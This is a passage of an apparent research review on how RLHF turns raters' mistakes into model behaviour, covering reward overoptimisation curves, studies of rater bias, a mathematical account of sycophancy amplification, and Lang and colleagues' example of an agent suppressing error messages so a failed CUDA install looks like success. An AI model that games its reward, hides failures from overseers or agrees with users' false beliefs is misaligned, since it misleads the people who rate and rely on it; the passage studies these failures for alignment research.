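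That experiment measured summary quality by rater preference. The over-trained summaries got high scores from the reward model but did not mislead the raters, who noticed that they were bad and rejected them. A summary containing a falsehood that no rater noticed would still have counted as good.

Human comparisons are too expensive for fitting detailed curves, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) served as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded what the gold model thought. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

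- d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases α governs the early gains and β the later losses. For best-of-N the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, that is a KL divergence of 6.25, or roughly best-of-1,400. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and it held.

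Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence when the policy was enlarged from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had a similar effect to stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the base policy, though the researchers thought this could depend on their training settings.

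Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If the noise and the gold score vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Such noise therefore can't explain the fall, which the researchers attribute mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

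The gold model stands in for the people who supply the labels, so the curves measure how far the learned reward drifts from the ratings. They can't show whether the ratings are accurate or the raters were misled. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is raters choosing an option that only appears to be what they want, like the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. The gold score could keep rising while the proportion of convincing falsehoods in a model's answers rose too.

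*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which continuing to optimise an imperfect reward must eventually lower true performance, and offers a way to choose where to stop.

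*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most detailed successor. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N up to 8,192. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship fit the results very closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. In the paper's theoretical model, the useful amount of KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the data, so training harder soon exceeds what the extra ratings can support.

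Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, and found the same pattern. This suggests that careless raters may be less of a concern. But the noise was random, and most common where two answers were nearly equal in quality, so the result does not extend to errors that raters share. The experiment also used no human raters and did not train a policy.

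*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) comes closer to measuring correctness. It plots accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, against N, the number of candidate answers the reward model chooses from. Accuracy rises at first and then falls as N grows. The paper's proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, and with it accuracy keeps rising. The curve contains no human verdicts, so it can't show whether people would have approved the wrong answers that the reward model picked. Stiennon and colleagues' curve includes human verdicts but doesn't measure correctness. Testing the argument about misleading raters requires both measures on the same answers at each level of optimization pressure.

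### Where there is no answer key

On many tasks nobody has a gold label, so a developer can observe only approval, which doesn't show how often the model is right. A 72.5 percent approval rate could come from a model that is right 72.5 percent of the time and is judged by perfect raters. It could also come from a model that is right half the time, if raters approve 85 percent of its correct answers and are fooled by 60 percent of its errors. Checking the reward model against ratings held back from its training won't help either, because those ratings can contain the same mistakes.

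Where experts can determine whether answers are correct, but doing so is expensive, they can audit a random sample of answers, including rejected ones. Auditing only approved answers would show how often approval is mistaken, but not f, which also depends on how many wrong answers the raters rejected. For forecasts and some kinds of advice, later events show whether the answer was correct. A cheaper test is to give a second group of raters much more time, or access to sources that the first group lacked. If the extra time lowers approval of the trained model's answers much more than approval of the base policy's, this suggests training has produced errors that raters miss in a quick check but catch with more time.

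Another approach is to plant known errors. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in some summaries and found that their reward models scored the original higher 93 to 97 percent of the time. Raters can take the same test, but it measures only how well they notice errors a researcher thought of, while training favours any errors they miss.

Even when experts don't know the right answers, researchers can sometimes use contradictions to calculate the minimum number of wrong answers that raters approved. They can sample the model repeatedly on each question, pick out pairs of answers that contradict each other, and show the two answers to different raters. At most one answer in each pair is right, so if raters approve 130 of the 200 answers in 100 pairs, at least 30 of the approved answers are wrong. The method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and training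 may make its answers more consistent without making them more correct.

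## Why raters approve wrong answers

The argument's first premise is that raters approve some wrong answers and that these mistakes follow patterns. The patterns matter more than the number of mistakes, because a reward model can only learn mistakes that have something in common.

### Random and patterned errors

Suppose each rater approves 30 percent of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has a 30 percent chance of fooling each rater, independently of the other raters, a majority of 5 raters will approve about 16 percent of wrong answers, and a majority of 25 will approve fewer than 2 percent. But if 30 percent of wrong answers share a feature that fools every rater, and the rest fool nobody, a majority will still approve 30 percent, whether there are 25 raters or 2,500. If the feature is visible in the text, a reward model can learn to reward it.

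Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging ratings can fail to remove errors even if raters work independently. For example, the strain of distressing work could push many raters the same way for months. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, without data, but the reasoning applies to any shared tendency, including raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

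### The effort of checking

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated their overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). They can see a refusal at a glance but usually have to look something up to find a factual error.

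First impressions also seem to affect the search for errors. The researchers included some answers written for a different prompt and told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request. Whether an answer fits the prompt doesn't affect whether its claims are true, but raters still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures presented as an AI system's readings of company reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. A rater who must justify a rejection but not an approval similarly faces more work for rejecting an answer. People sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people who favoured automation, so the choice of raters affects which errors get through.

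### A confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with factual errors was as follows:

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
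|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups of answers in the opposite order to the researchers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and assert less, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. The researchers knew what they were looking for and do not claim that their checks were strictly unbiased. But accepting the crowdworkers' figures would mean believing that authoritative answers contain factual errors less than a third as often as cautious ones. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

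Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to express their confidence in five languages. About 15 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, with a high of 18 percent in Mandarin. The researchers then showed bilingual people a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. In every language, people relied on confident openings often enough to risk accepting many errors. They tend to trust a plain answer, with no expression of confidence, even more than an emphatic one, so a model can gain unearned trust by leaving out its doubts.

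*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) offers evidence that wording itself changes what people accept. Adding a hedge to every wrong contribution from a model and none of the correct ones cut acceptance of the wrong ones from 59 to 34 percent, with no significant effect on the correct ones. But this required knowing which contributions were wrong, and there were only 36 of them. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 landed on correct contributions, and acceptance of the errors left without a hedge went from 56 to 62 percent.

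The evidence on length is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive, but longer answers may simply be more useful. Raters also resist some kinds of padding. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people preferred a specific technical answer while a preference model chose a vague one.

### A fluent explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. Participants were right 59 percent of the time without help, 74 percent with an explanation from ChatGPT and 73 percent with ten passages from Wikipedia. The explanation looked like the better tool because participants spent about one minute per claim with it, compared with two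 and a half minutes with the passages.

ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78 percent of the claims. Splitting the results by whether it was right gives a different picture of participants' accuracy:

| Help given | Where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
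| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants sided with wrong explanations 65 percent of the time and with correct ones 87 percent of the time, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.74. Unaided participants got about half of the same claims wrong, and seeing a wrong explanation raised that error rate by 14 percentage points. Each condition had only 16 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

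Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that nothing made them suspicious. Many said the explanation looked convincing because it quoted sources, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. When they rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. A more capable model presumably contradicts itself less often than the ChatGPT of 2023 did, so its readers would have this clue less often.

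### Preferences that shift

Some ratings may not express a settled judgment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychological research on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public RLHF dataset and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

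The 91 percent overstates how often people adopted the substituted answer. In 69 cases their reasons fitted their original choice, in 42 they fitted the substitute, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. The swap came after the choice and without a side-by-side comparison, so it didn't corrupt a label or show that the first choice was wrong. The result suggests that many choices rest on reasons too weak for people to remember or defend. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

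A more direct test of stability is to have the same person rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in existing data. They found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale, with an average difference of 35. They attributed 25 of these to content about which people have no real opinion, such as an exchange of greetings that one rater scored three times, as 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where raters scored how harmful requests were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

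Such swings are not typical. When requests had the same meaning, 71 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. The ratings were also scores, which people give less consistently than comparisons. If the swings were random, averaging over more raters would cancel them out.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistencies lean partly in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since someone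 who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Harm also has no answer key, so the reversals don't show which verdicts were mistaken.

### Models as judges

Using models instead of human raters changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu asked fifteen models to compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the answer it rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their first reply was still in the conversation. When that reply contained the choice but no reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

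Social pressure made models switch answers far more often than misinformation did. When the user described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better, the median switching rate was 91 percent across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled this test for the other two). Most of the fifteen models dated from 2024 or 2025 and were weaker than the leading models of 2026. A model that scores answers for training usually faces no such pressure from a user, so the result matters most where the text being judged can contain arguments aimed at the judge.

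### How many bad labels it takes

Wu also tested how much bad labelling a reward model can tolerate by randomly flipping a share of the labels before training. Wu measured signal by how far, on average, the model scored preferred answers above rejected ones. This gap halved when about 16 percent of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33 percent for one with 2 billion. Yet accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30 percent.

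The two results are compatible because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If raters prefer answer A to B 73 percent of the time, A should lead by one point. When 30 percent of the labels are flipped, A wins only 59 percent of comparisons and its lead shrinks to 0.37, but it still ranks first. A smaller lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

The damage from rating errors depends heavily on which pairs they affect. Flipping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, but flipping the 30 percent with the closest scores nearly destroyed it. Real raters probably also make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

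When half the labels were flipped, they carried no information, and choosing the best of 64 answers by the reward model's score was no better than choosing at random. This comparison used the scores of a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, so it doesn't measure correctness. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, and a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. Its scores also tended to rise with the length of the answer, although random labels cannot contain a preference for length, so a reward model that favours long answers may not have learned to do so from its raters.

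### When experts disagree

Hiring experts helps most if they agree on what a right answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 model responses to invented mental health messages. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

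Some of the three psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one said they put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and the third the person's cultural background. Three people are too few to show how common these priorities are, but not all of their disagreement should be counted as error. The average of their scores may be a compromise that none of them would defend, and adding more psychiatrists would make that average more precise without settling who is right.

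### How much better raters can do

Most of these studies used crowdworkers who had little reason to linger over a task, so one natural remedy is to give raters better conditions. Access to sources is the best-measured improvement. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, Wikipedia passages raised accuracy by 14 points overall. Where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who had only the passages did 19 points better than people who had only the explanation. People who had both did 8 points better than those with only the explanation, but with so few participants, that difference was not statistically significant. Sources may therefore help more if raters read them before seeing the model's argument.

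Raters' expertise and care also seem to matter a lot. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20 percent of ordinary answers, while their crowdworkers marked errors in only 4 percent, though this comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from those of time and motivation. They also found that people who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores more closely tied to those errors, so better instructions can help even without better raters. Close supervision, as in the work of Stiennon and colleagues, can make raters agree more with the researchers, but that doesn't show that their judgments are correct.

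Pay has a less certain effect. Performance bonuses made no consistent difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, and the earlier studies they review disagree. They also cite a finding that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when time is short. In the fact-checking experiment, the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10), but they set their own pace and may have spent longer on the claims they found hardest. Measuring the benefit of extra time would require randomly assigning different time limits.

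Unlimited time with the sources helps raters only if the sources contain the answer. The passages that Si and colleagues supplied contained all the necessary evidence for about four in five claims, and people did worse on the rest. For a new proof or a long program, there may be no passage to look up, so the rater has to work through the reasoning herself.

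## How training turns raters' errors into model behaviour

The second premise is that the reward model learns the patterns in raters' errors. The third is that optimisation then makes wrong answers that fit those patterns more common or more convincing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses both steps mathematically for one kind of error, agreeing with a user's false belief. The third premise is easiest to examine first, by taking the reward as given and working out what optimisation does to the policy.

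### Optimising a fixed reward

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

Here β stands for optimisation pressure. It is the reciprocal of the constant that multiplies the KL penalty, so a weak penalty means a large β. (It has nothing to do with the β in the overoptimisation curves.) This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

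In this formula, y is a response and r(y) is its reward. Training multiplies each response's base probability by exp(βr(y)), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 2, if one response scores one point more than another, training increases the ratio of its probability to the other's by a factor of about 7.4.

The exponential comes from the penalty. Under the best policy, reward minus penalty is the same for every response. If it weren't, the policy could do better by moving probability from responses where the difference is smaller to responses where it is larger. The penalty is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, so each extra point of reward multiplies the response's probability by a fixed factor.

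Now let g(y) be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the frequency of the behaviour = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur with high values of exp(βr) among those responses. The theorem has no term for truth, so the same rule applies whether the behaviour is agreeing with the user, inventing a figure or giving a correct proof.

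If a share p of the base policy's responses show the behaviour, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among the rest.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A user states a false belief. The base policy agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user the other 80 percent. Agreement gets a reward of 1.0, and correction gets 0.5.

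At β = 2, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 2.72 and Z is 3.65. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16, so agreement rises by 0.16 × 4.67 / 3.65, or about 20 percentage points, to about 40 percent. The table also covers stronger pressure and a base policy that agrees only 1 percent of the time.

| Agreement under the base policy | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

If raters choose agreement over correction 62 percent of the time, agreement has a half-point lead in reward. Training can turn this fairly mild preference into agreement in most such conversations. If correction has the half-point lead instead, agreement falls from 20 percent to 8 percent at β = 2 and to 3 percent at β = 4.

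The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly divided and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. A model that already strongly favours the true answer gives few agreeing responses for training to amplify, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect then practically disappears.

This protection depends on p, which is the chance of agreement after the user has stated the belief. A model that answers the neutral question correctly 99 percent of the time may still agree with the user in one conversation out of five once the user objects. The protection also weakens as pressure rises. Agreement becomes as likely as correction at a β of about 2.8 if p starts at 20 percent, and at about 9.2 if it starts at 1 percent. A lower starting p means more pressure is needed, but enough pressure will still make agreement more likely than correction as long as agreement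 earns the higher reward.

### Rare answers with high scores

Because the formula averages exp(βr) rather than r, a few responses with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing responses score 0 and the other, which is unusually persuasive, scores 5. The average reward is then 1 for correction and 0.05 for agreement. If the base policy agrees 20 percent of the time, the trained policy agrees 14 percent of the time at β = 0.5, about 19 percent at β = 1, and 88 percent at β = 2. At β = 2, nearly all the agreeing responses are of the persuasive kind.

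Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. In their example, the rare high-scoring responses are corrections, and strong optimisation helps. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms, its effect may be the opposite of what a test under light optimisation shows.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. Then

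change = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

This describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes the result reinforcement learning would reach if it worked perfectly. U depends only on how responses rank, not on the size of the reward gap. In the worked example, every agreeing response outranks every correction, so best-of-N agrees whenever at least one of the N draws does. That happens 59 percent of the time for N = 4 and 97 percent for N = 16, and these figures would be the same if agreeing responses scored only a hundredth of a point higher. Real scores overlap, so agreement would rise more slowly with N.

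### From ratings to reward

Where does the reward gap come from? Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which is the standard name for the rule that turns a difference between two scores into a chance of being preferred:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The rule also works in reverse. If raters prefer y with probability P, then y must lead by log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the choice.

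Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as possible. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two groups. Let B be the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction by exactly B. Under light pressure, the frequency of agreement then changes by about β × p(1 − p) × B.

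Under these assumptions, the second premise is nearly true by definition. Training fits the reward model to raters' choices, so a model that fits them perfectly reproduces their bias.

Agreement can win most comparisons, however, and still not become more common with training. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing responses each have a 60 percent chance of being chosen over a correction, but the remaining tenth are so fawning that raters choose them only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, because a lopsided loss counts for far more in B than a narrow win. Light optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer.

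Stronger optimisation soon eliminates fawning responses and makes subtler flattery more common. If the base policy agrees 20 percent of the time, agreement reaches 53 percent at β = 4. If raters punish blatant flattery but slightly prefer the subtle kind, training would produce a subtly sycophantic model.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses where B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that the reward gap is at least

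B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response, and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, the amount to subtract is 0.22. A consistent 56 percent preference for agreement would then guarantee a reward for it.

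Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because supportive answers feel better, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This is the case when users give feedback on replies to their own questions, but not when hired raters judge replies to someone else's.

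### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a remark in which the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's reply ("Are you sure?"). They generated 128 responses to each prompt, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

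The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but they favoured agreement often enough to matter. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the average agreeing response outscored the average correction. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

For the second test, the researchers divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreeing with the user, then ran best-of-N on a version of Llama 3 without RLHF training. As N grew, the model agreed more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. Across all the prompts, the same model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

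The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the first test. Responses written under an instruction to be supportive may also be warmer and less hedged, so the reward models may have been scoring style. The best-of-N test partly addresses this, because the Llama responses were written without those instructions and still moved in the predicted direction. Some prompts also contained no false belief. One listed template has the user suggest the correct answer, and one of the paper's examples asks for the model's favourite colour.

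A larger gap is that neither test used raters' comparisons. The experiments show that some reward models favour agreement and that selection then increases it, which supports the third premise for sycophancy. Given the theorem, we would expect the tilt towards agreement to have come from the raters, but the researchers did not measure B in any rating data. The preference for length in Wu's experiment with random labels suggests that a reward model can also acquire a tilt that doesn't come from raters.

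### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can go wrong in a similar way even when raters are unbiased, if they can't see everything the model did. The raters in its analysis know that their view is incomplete, so they consider what might have happened, weigh each possibility by how likely they think it is, and rate accordingly.

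In the main example, an AI agent has to install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add code to its command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation doesn't show up there.

Suppose that installing everything is worth 11 to the rater, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. A failed CUDA installation is worth −4 if the log shows it and −5 if the agent hides it, because she would rather know. When the agent hides a failure, the log looks just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. If she thinks the two explanations equally likely, she values that log at −2, halfway between −5 and 1. The hidden failure is worse than the open one but looks better. With a 50 percent chance that the installation works, the averages are:

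| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF learns from the right-hand column, so it selects the agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better because it makes the rater overestimate it more than she would overestimate the truly best policy. They use Park and colleagues' broad definition of "deceptive". Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that they assume only trial and error and don't claim that the agent can model the rater's beliefs. In the terms used here, the agent misleads the rater but may not be deceiving her.

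A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors, but with these values she would have to be at least 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

A rater's suspicion can also lead to worse behaviour. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing properly, and the rater is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which she values at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average, and her ratings of it also average −2.5, so RLHF selects an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy corrects the rater's underestimate of its behaviour but achieves less of what she wants.

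Emmons compares the two failures to a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Deceptive inflation is like sweeping the dirt under the couch, and overjustification is like carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see it.

Lang and colleagues prove that training towards the best-looking policy must produce at least one of the two failures if that policy is not among the truly best ones and the truly best one doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can only be larger if the overestimate is higher or the underestimate is lower.

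The measurements used for ordinary answers fit the same scheme. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and raters either approve or reject, the average overestimate is f(1 − C), the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. The average underestimate is (1 − h)C, the share that are right but rejected. Approval minus correctness equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. A rise in h lowers the underestimate, but it counts as overjustification only if the answers also get worse.

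The researchers also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and how she would interpret it. With a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly, this led to the action that was actually best in three of four test cases. It failed in the remaining case, shown in the table, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors. The algorithm therefore cannot infer from the rater's choices how she values one against the other.

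These tiny artificial environments show that an incentive exists, but they don't measure how often it affects real training. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the rater's beliefs stay fixed. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, the value its behaviour appeared to have would match its true value on average. Real raters presumably learn over a long project, and they would become more suspicious after discovering a few hidden failures.

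### A reward model that passes its tests

In the problems described so far, the reward model reproduces raters' judgments faithfully, but it can also mispredict them. Developers usually check for this by measuring its error on comparisons held back from training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* why a low error may not be enough. They compare the reward model's error with the regret of the resulting policy, which is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best available.

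A low enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic distributions of test data allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch and think it arises mainly because the policy's output changes during training. They find similar problems when training penalises movement away from the base policy, as RLHF does.

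Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains a peculiar phrase, and the reward model wrongly scores such responses three points above all others. The phrase appears in about 0.02 percent of test comparisons, too few to visibly change the reward model's measured accuracy. At β = 4, however, training multiplies the odds of a response containing the phrase by about 160,000, so 94 percent of the trained policy's responses contain it. The KL divergence is about 8.5, lower than the 14 and 18 that Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisers reached, so a penalty of ordinary strength would not necessarily prevent this.

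*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will favour. Experiments suggest that standard tests are only a rough guide to how well a reward model will work in training. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, but even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although some mistakes don't harm training and others help it. A measure that weighted mistakes by their likely harm usually predicted the results of training better, but the correlation could still be weak.

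One remedy is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new ratings by giving more weight to existing comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. The method improved results on summaries and chatbot answers. However, because it brings the reward model closer to raters' preferences, it should also reproduce any mistakes in those preferences more accurately.

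### Limits of the theory

The exponential formula assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, and Shapira and colleagues accept that limited data and overoptimisation could alter the predicted effects. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. If the model learns to agree on prompts where the reward favours agreement, that habit could spread to other prompts. Since the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts tested, a habit of correcting could equally well spread to prompts where the reward favours agreement.

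The theory covers only changes in how often the model gives responses that already have some probability under the base policy, not the learning of new responses. This reweighting is enough to make wrong answers more convincing on average, even if the model produces no argument it could not have produced before. Suppose that 20 percent of the wrong answers to a question fool raters and that these score one point higher than the rest. At β = 2, by the same arithmetic as before, reweighting raises the false positive rate from 20 to 65 percent.

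A stronger form of the worry is that training teaches the model methods of persuasion that the base policy would practically never use. The formula covers these too, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. But training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and in practice it will never produce one with a probability of one in a trillion. The model would have to learn these methods gradually, with each round of training making slightly more persuasive answers common enough for the next round to build on. We can't tell from the formula whether this actually happens, or whether the model would find better ways to be right before it found better ways to seem right.

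## The experiment in which human judges became less accurate, and the challenge to it

The fourth premise is that what fools the reward model also fools people, so testing it requires human judges. Wen and colleagues presented the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They trained language models with RLHF and found that human judges then made more mistakes when evaluating the models' answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, reran part of the experiment and concluded that bugs may explain much of the result.

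### Two tasks and three rewards

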